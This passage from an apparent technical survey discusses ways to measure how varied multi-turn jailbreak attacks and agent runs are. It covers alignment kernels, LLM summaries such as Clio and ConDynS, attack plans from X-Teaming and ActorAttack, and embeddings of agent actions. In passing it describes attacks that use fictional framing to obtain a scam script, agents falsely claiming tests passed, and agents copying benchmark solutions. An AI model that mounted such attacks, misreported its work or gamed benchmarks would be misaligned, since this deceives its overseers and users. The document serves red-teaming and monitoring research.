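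Time warping also violates the triangle inequality, as *Sparsification of the Alignment Path Search Space in Dynamic Time Warping* (2017) points out. In the example, B and D are 0.75 apart, although B is 0.67 from A and A is at distance 0 from D. Converting a distance d into a similarity with exp(−γd), a common choice, doesn't guarantee a valid kernel, according to *A decoupled alignment kernel for peptide membrane permeability predictions* (2025). Here the similarity is not a valid kernel for any positive γ, because A and D have similarity 1 but differ in their similarity to C.

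*Emotional Expression Classification using Time-Series Kernels* (2013) replaces the matrix with a positive semidefinite one. Cuturi and colleagues instead added a constant to the diagonal, just large enough to remove the negative eigenvalues. For the Vendi score, the tester would then have to divide the matrix by the new diagonal value to bring each item's similarity to itself back to 1, which makes every pair look less similar. If the lowest eigenvalue were −0.5, a similarity of 1 between two conversations would fall to 0.67, and the diversity score would rise. Two attackers could also need different constants, so a fair comparison would use the same one for both. In the earlier example, the negative eigenvalue is only about −0.007, so the repair would hardly change the score. A tester should check the size of the negative eigenvalue before relying on the score.

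The other option is to use a kernel that is valid from the start. Cuturi and colleagues' global alignment kernel adds up the scores of all possible alignments instead of keeping only the best one. If k(i, j) is the similarity of message i and message j, the calculation is

M(i, j) = k(i, j) × [M(i − 1, j) + M(i, j − 1) + M(i − 1, j − 1)]

The recursion starts from M(0, 0) = 1, with zeros in the rest of the first row and column, and takes no more steps than time warping. The result is a valid kernel if k/(1 + k) is also a valid kernel. A suitable choice is k = χ/(1 − χ), where χ = ½ exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²).

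With σ = 1, and after scaling so that each conversation has similarity 1 to itself, the example gives these similarities:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A and D (one turn of delay) | 0.60 |
| C and D (framing added) | 0.15 |
| A and C (framing removed) | 0.12 |
| A and B (reversed order) | 0.005 |

Most testers would want this pattern. The near-copies are by far the most similar pair without being identical, and the Vendi score is about 3.6 out of a possible 4.

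The method did well on recordings of spoken letters, with an error rate of 5.4 percent against 11.5 percent for a kernel based on time warping. But Cuturi and colleagues found that each recording's raw similarity to itself was many orders of magnitude larger than its similarity to any other. In a Vendi score, that would make almost every item count as distinct. They took logarithms to reduce the differences, but this no longer guaranteed a valid kernel, so they had to repair the matrix after all. The problem should be milder for conversations of three to seven attacker turns, which are much shorter than sequences of sound measurements taken every 10 milliseconds. The result would still depend on σ, which the tester would have to choose for messages whose embeddings are much closer together than the perpendicular vectors in the example.

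## Embedding a summary instead of the transcript

All the methods so far compare the words that the speakers used, so a difference in subject can hide a shared approach. Another option is to have a language model describe each conversation and then compare the descriptions:

1. Write one fixed instruction, such as "Describe in two sentences how the user approached the request."
2. Give a language model the instruction and a full transcript, and store its answer.
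3. Do the same for every conversation, with the same model and settings.
4. Embed the answers and calculate the distances between them as usual.

Embedding a summary avoids truncation, because the language model reads the whole transcript and the encoder reads only the summary. A conversation of several thousand tokens might become a summary of 100. A summary can also express the order of the turns through its choice of words. "Opened with the request" and "worked up to the request" use different words, so even an encoder that registers order poorly can use that difference.

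Embeddings of raw conversations seem to miss this kind of information. *Finding Diamonds in Conversation Haystacks* (Lee, Song and Kim, 2025) tested 16 encoders on searches for conversations that fit a written description, using 1,583 queries and 9,146 conversations. The best encoders reached an NDCG@10 of about 0.51 overall, but none reached 0.17 on queries about how a conversation develops. For example, a search for a user who grows increasingly satisfied returned a conversation where the user was happy from the start. Escalation is also a gradual change, so encoders may miss it too. However, the benchmark tested matching one-line queries to conversations, not comparing conversations with each other, and it didn't include summaries.

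Summaries did help in *Effective and Efficient Conversation Retrieval for Dialogue State Tracking* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). The system searches 100 labelled service dialogues for the five most similar to the current one and shows them as examples to a language model, which then has to record every detail of what the user wants. Searching by summaries instead of raw dialogues raised the share of fully correct records from 13.6 to 17.5 percent with one encoder and from 15.6 to 17.9 percent with another. An encoder trained to place a raw dialogue close to its summary reached 19.3 percent, and it needs no summary of the new dialogue. But the training took 56,776 pairs of dialogues and summaries, and every summary described only what the user wanted, not how the user asked for it.

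### The question decides which conversations are neighbours

Suppose the user wants a scam script in both conversation A (neutral question, framing, request) and conversation C (two neutral questions, then the request). Conversation E follows the same steps as A, but the user asks for a false news story. A's nearest neighbour then depends on what the summary describes.

| Question | Summary of A | Summary of C | Summary of E | A's nearest neighbour |
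|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | A scam script | A scam script | A false news story | C |
| How did the user approach the request? | Through fiction | Plainly, after small talk | Through fiction | E |

In practice, a summary may mix intent and approach, as in "The user asked for a scam script by way of a short story." Suppose the two are perpendicular parts of the embedding, and the intent part is twice as long. A is then 0.2 from C, which shares its intent, and 0.8 from E, which shares its approach, so intent again determines the nearest neighbour even though the question was about approach. Song and colleagues found that intent affects similarity far more than strategy does, so the instruction should tell the model to leave the intent out of the summary. This helps even when all the attacks share an intent, because mentioning it shrinks the distance between two different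 approaches from 1 to 0.2 in this example.

Suppose the instruction for summarizing the four example conversations is to state when the explicit request came and whether the user relied on fiction. Each answer adds one unit vector to the embedding, and the vectors for different answers are perpendicular.

| Pair | Distance most testers would want | "What did the user ask for?" | "When did the request come, and did the user rely on fiction?" |
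|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0 | 0 |
| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0 | 0.5 |

The second question gives almost exactly the distances most testers would want, but only because it names the two features that distinguish the examples. It would miss any difference the tester hadn't thought of. A tester who wants to keep delayed copies would also have to ask about the length of the opening.

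### Clio: summaries of a chosen aspect

The best-known system of this kind is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. A small language model summarizes each conversation by answering a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", in at most two sentences. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 embeds the summaries, and k-means groups the embeddings into clusters. A larger model then names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside.

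Analysts can run the same conversations through Clio with a different question. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question influences which conversations end up close together, and give the user's prompting style as one alternative to asking about the topic. Summaries are also cheap. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries.

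Clio has found real misuse that repeats the same approach across conversations. In one cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Several of the campaigns Clio found used formats that simple text matching would have missed.

The researchers validated Clio in two ways. First, they read 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93 percent for random conversations and 98 percent for ones that safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. Second, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories, and Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which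 affected both the summaries and the artificial conversations, and part to overlap between the categories.

These results are good evidence that summaries work for sorting conversations by topic, but weaker evidence that they work for comparing attacks. A summary can be accurate and still leave out how the user worked up to a request. The 20 categories were subjects, such as financial planning, so Clio could sort the conversations correctly without any information about the order of the turns.

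A later project applied Clio to more than four million conversations to see which economic tasks people do with Claude, according to *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote their own simplified version of Clio because Anthropic had not published the code. They kept the summaries because summaries bring together conversations with similar content but different structure. That is useful for studying topics, but a tester studying escalation wants the structure to count and so needs to ask a different question.

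Later tests of Clio-style systems have focused on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from their output. *CanaryBench* (2026) clustered 3,000 conversations and found leaks when the cluster summaries quoted users' text. Neither tests whether the distance between two summaries reflects a difference in approach.

### ConDynS: aligning descriptions of how a conversation unfolds

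ConDynS was designed to compare how conversations unfold, whatever they are about. Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics*, developed it on online debates, where one user tries to change another's mind. It uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for every step:

1. The model summarises how the conversation unfolds, including its tone, the speakers' strategies and how these change, while leaving out the topic.
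2. It splits the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as "Speaker 2 questions Speaker 1's position" followed by "Speaker 1 clarifies it".
3. It reads this list alongside the transcript of the other conversation and gives each pattern a score from 0 to 1. A pattern that doesn't appear there scores 0. One that appears immediately after a match for the previous pattern scores 1. Patterns that appear out of order or after a gap score less.
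4. It repeats step 3 in the other direction, with the second conversation's patterns and the first conversation's transcript.

If the first conversation has n patterns with scores s₁, …, sₙ, then

(c₁ → c₂) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

ConDynS(c₁, c₂) = ½ [(c₁ → c₂) + (c₂ → c₁)]

The two directions can differ. If one conversation copies the other and adds turns at the end, the longer one contains all the patterns of the shorter one, but the shorter one lacks some of the longer one's patterns.

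The method compares a summary list with a transcript because the list puts the patterns in a clearer order, but only the transcript contains all of them. The list can miss patterns that overlap or that the summariser left out as unimportant.

For the four example conversations, suppose the model lists consecutive neutral questions as one pattern. Suppose also that a pattern scores 1 if it directly follows a match for the previous pattern and 0.5 if it appears elsewhere, and that the first pattern scores 1 wherever it appears. Comparing A's patterns with B's transcript then gives 1 for the neutral question and 0.5 for each of the other two patterns, which average 0.67. Comparing B's patterns with A's transcript gives the same average, so the distance is 0.33.

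| Pair | Distance most testers would want | 1 − ConDynS |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (reversed order) | Large | 0.33 |
| A and C (framing removed) | Large | 0.38 |
| A and D (one turn of delay) | Small | 0 |
| C and D (framing added) | Large | 0.38 |

If the model listed D's two neutral questions separately, A and D would be about 0.06 apart, which may suit a tester who wants to keep delayed copies. The result depends on how finely the model divides the summary. The half marks are also an assumption, because the real method leaves the size of the penalty to the language model. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are hard to interpret without a specific rubric.

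### The test on triplets

Jung and colleagues had no conversations with known degrees of similarity, so they constructed some. They started with 50 real debates for which people had already written summaries of how the conversation unfolded. These came in pairs on similar topics, in which one debate descended into a personal attack and the other didn't. Each debate served as the anchor of one triplet:

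1. The anchor is the real conversation.
2. The positive is a new conversation that a language model wrote from the anchor's summary, so it should unfold in a similar way.
3. The negative is a new conversation that the model wrote from the summary of the paired debate, so it should unfold differently.

A measure is right about a triplet if it rates the anchor as more similar to the positive than to the negative. Guessing would be right half the time.

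The researchers ran the 50 triplets under three conditions. In the first, all three conversations had the same topic. In the second, the positive and negative both had a different topic from the anchor. In the third, which they call adversarial, the positive had a different topic and the negative had the anchor's topic. A measure that tracks topic will pick the negative nearly every time in this third condition.

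| What the measure compares | Same topic | Different topic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, by cosine similarity | 52% | 50% | 2% |
| Transcripts, by BERTScore | 62% | 56% | 10% |
| Transcripts, as rated by a language model | 58% | 68% | 44% |
| Summaries, by cosine similarity | 66% | 74% | 66% |
| Summaries, by BERTScore | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Summaries, as rated by a language model | 80% | 72% | 56% |
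| Two lists of patterns, aligned | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| ConDynS (list of patterns and transcript, aligned) | 92% | 94% | 86% |

BERTScore matches the individual tokens of two texts instead of comparing one vector for each text.

The transcript embeddings got only one of 50 triplets right (2 percent) and almost always followed the topic, which is a reason not to use them to compare attacks with different intents. The same-topic condition is more relevant to attacks that share an intent, and there the transcript embeddings did no better than guessing.

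The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cut every text at 256 tokens, which may partly explain why it did poorly when the topic was misleading. Truncation can't be the only cause, because a language model that rated the similarity of two transcripts had no such limit and also did poorly in those cases.

Replacing the transcript with a summary clearly removes most of the influence of topic, since accuracy in the adversarial condition rises from 2 to 66 percent. The improvement from 52 to 66 percent in the same-topic condition is less certain, because it comes from only seven of 50 triplets and the margin of error around 66 percent is about 13 points.

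ConDynS does much better still, and Jung and colleagues conclude that this shows the importance of order. That is plausible, but ConDynS also replaces the encoder with a language model given worked examples of how to score. Asking a language model to rate two summaries already gave 80 percent in the same-topic condition. A fairer test of the role of order would run ConDynS with the same model and examples but without the penalties for order and gaps.

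The test also favors methods based on summaries. The positive and its anchor share only what the summary mentions, so anything a summary leaves out can only make the other methods less accurate. The researchers reduced this problem by generating the conversations from human-written summaries and scoring them with machine-written ones, but both kinds of summary describe the same sort of features.

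It is less clear whether attacks would be harder to tell apart than debates. They might be, because two successful attacks on one intent end in much the same place, while the paired debates differed in whether they turned hostile. But the people who wrote the summaries saw only the earlier part of each debate and couldn't report whether it ended in a personal attack, so the measures had to work from differences that appeared before the outcome.

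Jung and colleagues used ConDynS to compare the diversity of two sets of 100 real debates. Debates in which the user changed their mind had an average similarity of 0.52 to one another, compared with 0.39 for those in which the user didn't. Successful persuasion was therefore less varied than failed persuasion, even though all the debates had between four and six messages. If the same is true of attacks, scoring only the successful ones will give a lower diversity than scoring all of them.

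Applying ConDynS to attacks would require a new summary instruction. The researchers rewrote theirs for sitcom dialogues and for German Wikipedia discussions, and kept the other steps unchanged. They stress that the method can compare only the features that the summaries capture.

ConDynS also needs many more language model calls than plain summary embeddings. For ten attacks on each of HarmBench's 159 intents, plain summary embeddings would need 1,590 calls. ConDynS would need those plus 1,590 calls to list the patterns and 14,310 to align the 7,155 pairs in both directions.

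### Attack plans as descriptions written in advance

Some attackers, such as X-Teaming, write a plan of the attack before it begins. X-Teaming's plans list the persona, context, approach and steps of the conversation. A tester can embed these plans without summarising the transcripts, as Rahman and colleagues did when they compared X-Teaming with ActorAttack.

| Attacker | Diversity of plans | Diversity of executed messages |
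|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 0.702 | 0.466 |
| ActorAttack | 0.278 | 0.288 |

The plan and message scores measure different kinds of text, so the difference between them doesn't show that X-Teaming loses a third of its diversity when it carries out its plans, or that ActorAttack loses none. A plan is a few phrases about a role and a setting. A message is part of a conversation about the intent, and the shared subject makes messages more alike. The two plan scores also cover different kinds of text, since ActorAttack's plans are pairs of an actor and a relationship, taken from an existing dataset.

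The samples also differ. Rahman and colleagues drew ten plans at random for each harmful behaviour, whether or not they led to a successful attack, but the messages came only from successful attacks. If only certain kinds of plan succeed, the messages would be less varied than the plans even if the attacker followed every plan exactly.

The plan score also leaves out the list of steps, which is the part of the plan that matters most for escalation. It covers only the persona, context and approach. For a request to write a technical support scam, ten plans had an average diversity of 0.82, with personas that included a technology journalist, a psychologist and a drama teacher. The score would be just as high if every persona asked the same three questions in the same order.

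A plan may not match the conversation that follows. X-Teaming rewrites messages when the target becomes less cooperative, and it adds steps when a plan runs out without success. Crescendo uses a single fixed strategy, so its plans would have a diversity of 0, even though random sampling varied its conversations in *MT-JailBench*.

To measure how much of the plans' diversity remains once the attacks are carried out, a tester could have a language model summarise each completed attack's transcript under the same headings as its plan. The diversity scores for the plans and the summaries would then cover the same attacks and the same kind of text. The tester could also compare each plan with the summary of its transcript to see how closely the attacker followed the plan.

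Published scores for the same attacker vary widely even without plans. *OpenRT* (2026), a software framework for red-teaming, reports a diversity of 0.795 for X-Teaming and 0.766 for Crescendo. The X-Teaming score is far above the 0.466 in the table.

### Weaknesses of summaries, and how to check for them

The most serious objection is that the instruction decides what counts as different. A tester could raise an attacker's score by asking about personas instead of steps. Every representation involves a choice like this, but an instruction puts it in words that other people can read and dispute. The tester should fix the instruction before seeing any scores and publish it with the results. Trying it on edited transcripts first also helps. If delaying an attack by one turn changes the summary more than removing its fictional framing does, the instruction should be revised. If the tester asks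 several questions, separate scores are more informative than a combined one because they show whether the attacks vary in persona, pace or something else.

Stock phrasing can make all the summaries look alike. Clio's summaries of requests all begin with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", because its designers supply those words as the start of every answer. The shared phrase shrinks the distances between embeddings, just as a shared intent does. This matters little when both attackers are summarised under the same instruction, but their scores can't be compared with scores from another instruction. Removing the phrase before embedding solves most of the problem. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes a related fault, in which the model repeats part of its instruction instead of summarising the text. Searching the summaries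 for the instruction's wording will find these cases.

Showing the summariser contrasting examples also reduces generic phrasing. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) found this critical for its summaries of clusters of student posts. But using contrasting examples is risky when measuring diversity. A model asked to describe how one attack differs from the others will describe differences even between near-copies, and each summary will depend on which other attacks are in the set.

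Summaries also lose details. In Clio's validation, the main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests, usually keeping the more harmful ones. This is a problem for comparing multi-turn attacks, because attacks with the same intent share the harmful request and differ in the harmless turns before it. Asking for a numbered list of steps, with the turn where each one occurs, makes omissions easier to spot and lets a person catch invented details by checking whether each step appears in the cited turn. Checking a few dozen summaries by hand would give a rough error rate for each attacker, which matters more than the overall rate if one attacker's conversations are longer.

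A model may refuse to summarise a harmful transcript, and stock refusals would make the set look less diverse than it is. Refusals can't have been common in Clio, since 98 percent of the flagged conversations had accurate summaries. Clio instructs the model not to hesitate over harmful topics, because monitoring requires specific descriptions. A tester should still count the refusals for each attacker. Dropping them without comment would bias the score, because the model probably refuses to describe the most explicit attacks. Removing the target's harmful output from the transcript, or switching to another summariser, may produce the missing summaries.

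Finally, the same transcript can get a different summary on each run. To measure this noise, the tester can summarise every conversation twice and find the average distance between the two versions. If the embeddings have length 1 and the runs are independent, then on average

distance due to the conversations = distance between different conversations − distance between repeated summaries

Suppose one attacker's conversations are 0.30 apart and its repeated summaries are 0.12 apart, while another attacker's figures are 0.28 and 0.05. The first attacker has the higher raw score, but after subtracting the distance between repeated summaries, the second has more variety, at 0.23 against 0.18.

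Another remedy is to average the embeddings of several summaries, which reduces the noise but requires more model calls. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* instead generates ten candidates and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the average embedding.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated summaries nearly identical, but it doesn't make them right. The summary may still be only one of several reasonable descriptions, and a small change in the instruction could produce another. It is therefore better to repeat the summaries with a reworded instruction or a different model. Jung and colleagues report single runs at temperature 0, so their main results include no estimate of this noise, but they also repeated the test with GPT-4o. The accuracy of summary embeddings changed by 2 to 6 points. Aligning two lists of patterns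 was less stable, with accuracy falling from 84 to 72 percent in the adversarial condition, while the accuracy of ConDynS rose from 86 to 96 percent.

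## Embedding the actions and observations of an agent

Unlike an ordinary conversation, an agent's run contains actions that change files, accounts or other systems, and the results those actions return. A tester mostly wants to compare the actions, even though the results make up most of the text.

### What a run contains

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write the run of a coding agent as a sequence:

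system prompt, user prompt, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …

The system prompt gives standing instructions, and the user prompt sets the task. The model then reasons (r), acts (a), usually by calling a tool, and receives an observation (o), such as a file's contents or an error log. Lindenbauer and colleagues call each group of three a turn, but "step" is clearer because a turn in a conversation is a single message.

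An agent's run usually ends with a final answer, which may misreport what happened. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 250,000 real sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. One recurring fault was that agents claimed tests had passed without having run any.

The speaker labels can also be misleading, because the software around the model, called the harness, adds reminders, skill instructions and scheduled messages under the user's role. Users wrote 75 percent of the input turns in Claude Code sessions but only 31 percent in OpenClaw sessions. A tester who selects the "user" messages to isolate an attacker's words could therefore embed mostly automatic text.

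### Why the text misleads an encoder

When Lindenbauer and colleagues ran the coding agent SWE-agent, observations made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average step. A small invented example shows how this affects an embedding.

Suppose three runs start from the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each makes one tool call. The first reads a file and gets back 1,000 tokens of contents. The second deletes the same file and gets no output. The third reads a different file of the same length. Each call has ten tokens: five for fixed syntax, four for the file's name and one for the operation, "read" or "delete". Suppose also that each distinct part has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and that a run's vector is the sum of its parts' vectors, weighted by their share of the tokens, as in mean pooling.

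| Text in the vector | Read and delete, same file | Read and read, different files |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Instructions and call | 0.000001 | 0.000016 |
| Call only | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Every row reverses what most testers would want, which is a large distance in the first column and a small one in the second. When the vector covers the whole run, the distances come almost entirely from the file contents. Without the contents, the shared instructions make all three runs look identical. Even when the vector covers only the call, changing the file's name counts 16 times as much as changing "read" to "delete", because the name is longer.

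In a real encoder, "delete" could also change the vectors of the words around it. But an encoder with a limit of 512 tokens would cut off the input before the call, so all three runs would get the same vector.

Real runs have the same problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) warns that raw action text can cluster by codebase instead of by purpose, and that rare nouns from tool output dominate the embedding. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar actions. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely 18 models resembled a reference model in phrasing and in tool use, and the two scores correlated at only 0.49.

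### Embedding each action and observation separately

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, embed every action and every observation as a separate text, and leave out the instructions and the reasoning. Their aim was to predict whether a run would succeed, not to measure diversity. Their method, Precog-RM, works like this:

1. A frozen encoder, text-embedding-3-large, turns each action and each observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers. "Frozen" means that training doesn't change it.
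2. A learned linear map reduces each vector to 128 numbers.
3. A two-layer transformer adjusts each vector in light of the others in the run.
4. Masked mean pooling averages the adjusted vectors into one vector for the run. The mask excludes the padding that software adds to shorter runs.
5. For each new task, a few runs labelled as passing and a few labelled as failing go through the same steps. The average vector of each group serves as a reference point.
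6. If a new run is at distance d₁ from the passing reference and d₂ from the failing one, its predicted chance of success is exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)).

Training repeats this procedure 10,000 times. Each round picks one task, uses four passing and four failing runs as references, and adjusts steps 2 and 3 to improve the predictions for four other runs of each kind.

The data came from three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (calls to software functions) and AgentClinic (a doctor agent that interviews a simulated patient and orders tests). Three models each produced 50 runs per task. Gill and colleagues kept only tasks with both passing and failing runs and held out a third of each benchmark's tasks for testing.

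The paper compares Precog-RM with three simpler classifiers. Nearest centroid averages all the embeddings in a run and compares the result with the averages for passing and failing runs. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the same run averages but separates passing from failing runs with a curved boundary. FastText groups similar steps into numbered states and classifies a run by the states, or short sequences of states, it contains. All three were fitted to about 33 labelled runs of each test task, while Precog-RM used the same runs only as references.

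The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random passing run scores higher than a random failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The fastText column shows the best result from three sequence lengths.

| Benchmark and model | Nearest centroid | SVM | fastText | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| τ²-Bench, Qwen3-80B | 0.862 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
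| τ²-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.787 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen3-80B | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic, Qwen3-80B | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic, GPT-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.781 |

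The SVM's strong performance may be the most useful result for measuring diversity. It uses only a plain average of frozen embeddings, so embedding actions and observations separately preserves much of what distinguishes good runs from bad ones, even without Precog-RM's training.

Precog-RM has the highest score in seven of the nine rows, usually by a small margin. Its advantage is larger when labelled runs are scarce. With one passing and one failing run per task, it scored 0.87 on τ²-Bench, while the best simple classifier scored 0.75. With eight of each, Precog-RM scored 0.93 and the classifier 0.87.

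Randomness in the final diagnosis partly explains AgentClinic's lower scores. Gill and colleagues had the model give its final diagnosis ten more times from the same finished interview. In 17 to 34 percent of runs, depending on the model, the ten diagnoses were a real mix of right and wrong, so nothing earlier in the run could have determined the outcome.

A version of Precog-RM also works on unfinished runs, and Gill and colleagues used it to stop runs early while training another agent. One setting cut training computation by 47.3 percent. With that setting, the agent succeeded on 31.9 percent of new tasks, compared with 35.0 percent under normal training, a difference within the variation between repeated trainings.

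### What the method leaves out

Gill and colleagues left out reasoning because it didn't improve the predictions. Reasoning alone gave an AUROC of 0.886, but adding it to the actions and observations lowered the score from 0.910 to 0.906. This test covered only one model on one benchmark, because the reasoning of the other two models is hidden.

The result also concerns only outcomes. An agent that deletes a file by mistake and one that deletes it to hide an error may make the same call. A tester who wants to count these as different behaviours needs to include the reasoning, preferably scored separately so that its length doesn't outweigh the actions.

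Precog-RM also ignores order. In a design test, giving the transformer each step's position lowered the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.814, and shuffling the steps then made almost no difference (0.811). Gill and colleagues therefore left position out. Without it, the transformer and the average give the same result for any order of steps. An agent that deletes a file and then asks for permission would get the same vector as one that asks first, if the text of each step were the same.

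Order may still matter for some tasks. For GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, fastText did best when it used pairs of consecutive states. But it scored 0.913 even without order information, so order explains only part of its lead over Precog-RM.

The learned representation doesn't generalize to new kinds of task. When Gill and colleagues trained the network on two benchmarks and tested it on the third, it did worse than the same network with random weights (for example, 0.763 against 0.807 on BFCLv3). Training had erased useful differences that the frozen embeddings contained. The representation generalized much better to new models on a benchmark used in training.

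### Different routes to the same result

A more basic problem with using Precog-RM's vectors to measure diversity is that the model is trained to give similar vectors to all successful runs of a task.

Suppose two successful runs take different routes, and their vectors lie on opposite sides of the passing reference, each 1 unit from it. The failing reference is 4 units from the passing one, at a right angle to the line between the runs. The formula in step 6 gives each run a 96 percent chance of success. If training moves both runs onto the passing reference, that chance rises only to 98 percent, but the distance between the runs falls from 2 to 0, so the diversity score no longer reflects their different routes.

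Gill and colleagues did not test how far this happens, and their training doesn't require a complete merger. But it still encourages merging, which is a problem in red-teaming because testers usually want to compare the successful attacks, and those all have the same outcome.

An agent can benefit from learning different routes to the same goal. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to vary the places it visited while doing simulated household tasks. The average distance between successful runs, measured by the locations visited, rose from 0.086 to 0.132, a change that would not appear in a representation that recorded only success. The success rate fell only from 91.6 to 90.5 percent. On tasks with known alternative solutions, when something in the environment was disrupted, the success rate was 7.5 percentage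 points higher with their method than with ordinary training.

One advantage of training on outcomes is that if a task fails whenever the agent deletes the file, the training objective favors moving the read and delete runs apart, however similar their text is. This makes the method suitable for checking whether a set contains both safe and harmful runs. To measure variety among runs with the same outcome, it is better to average the frozen embeddings from step 1 or align them as sequences.

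### Summaries of agent transcripts

A summary can keep the action and drop most of the text around it. The usual weaknesses of summaries still apply, and with agents the tester must also choose whether to summarise each action or the whole run.

Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, uses a language model to summarise each action in about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why. The model is instructed to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, ignore the content of successful output, and say when an action failed. Hodoscope then embeds the summaries and highlights actions that are more common in one group of runs than in the others. It revealed that some agents were copying solutions from the project history in Commit0, a coding benchmark. After the maintainers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 percent.

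Zhong and colleagues checked the summaries indirectly. They refined the instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, checking that similar actions in different codebases had similar embeddings. They also counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. Embedding summaries instead of raw text lowered the average from 3 to 1 on one benchmark, from 8 to 4 on another and from 31 to 3 on a third, though the gain on the third varied a lot between repetitions. This count measures how quickly a reviewer would find one kind of action, not whether the distances between actions are right.

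In the file example, summaries of this kind would be different for reading and deleting, and the same for the two reads. But they would also be the same for deleting a temporary file and deleting the only backup, because the instructions tell the model to omit file names. A tester concerned about harm could ask the model to include the type of target, such as "a backup", but not its exact name.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a language model to describe each whole run under six headings, including how the agent planned and how it checked its work. It then embeds the descriptions with an encoder and clusters them separately for each heading.

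The main text reports no human check of the descriptions, but one result suggests that they track real behaviour. About a fifth of runs fell into the category for checking against a reference when agents had no tool for scoring answers against the correct solution, and the share roughly tripled when they had one. However, the model saw information about each run's score before describing it. It may have described the same behaviour more favourably in successful runs, in which case the embedding would again partly reflect the outcome.

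Min and colleagues reduced each of 20,000 sessions to two short phrases, one for the subject area and one for the type of task, then embedded and clustered the phrases. Another language model named the clusters and checked that each was coherent. This check can miss sessions that the phrases describe wrongly, because the clusters containing them can still be coherent.

The most direct check of summaries comes from a system that doesn't embed them. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original records of Claude operating a computer. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. As with Clio, a diversity study would also need to check that the summaries preserve the order of the steps.

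### Runs that exceed the encoder's limit

Min and colleagues found that the context at the last turn of a session averaged 62,309 tokens for Claude Code and 43,020 for OpenClaw. Even an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, far more than the small encoders in common use accept, would cover only 13 percent of the average Claude Code context and 19 percent of the average OpenClaw context. The tester therefore has to choose what to discard.

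Embedding each step separately loses the connections between steps. For example, the command "run it again" gets the same vector no matter what it repeats. A single observation can also exceed the embedding model's input limit, so Gill and colleagues cut each BFCLv3 text at 8,000 characters. In runs with several agents, the text of a step may not show which agent acted. *StepFinder* (2026), which looks for the step that caused a failure, therefore gives each step a second embedding for the agent's identity.

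Comparing the steps also takes more work. The average Claude Code session had 52 tool calls, which gives about 105 action and observation vectors. Aligning two such sessions would take about 11,000 comparisons, versus 25 for a pair of five-turn conversations. Matching steps by number would require fewer comparisons, but Yang and colleagues warn that it compares unrelated content when runs differ in length.

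Another option is to drop the tool results. If observations make up 84 percent of a 62,309-token session, about 10,000 tokens remain, which is still slightly over the limit. Dropping the results also removes the effects of the actions. Two agents may send the same delete command, but one deletes the file and the other gets a "permission denied" error. Keeping a short status for each result, such as "succeeded" or the first line of an error, preserves this difference and adds few tokens.

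Gill and colleagues' results suggest that actions alone contain most of the information about outcomes. Using only the actions lowered the AUROC of the simple averages by less than 0.02 in seven of nine cases, and by at most 0.048. This somewhat supports leaving out observations, though two runs with the same outcome may still differ in what the agent saw.

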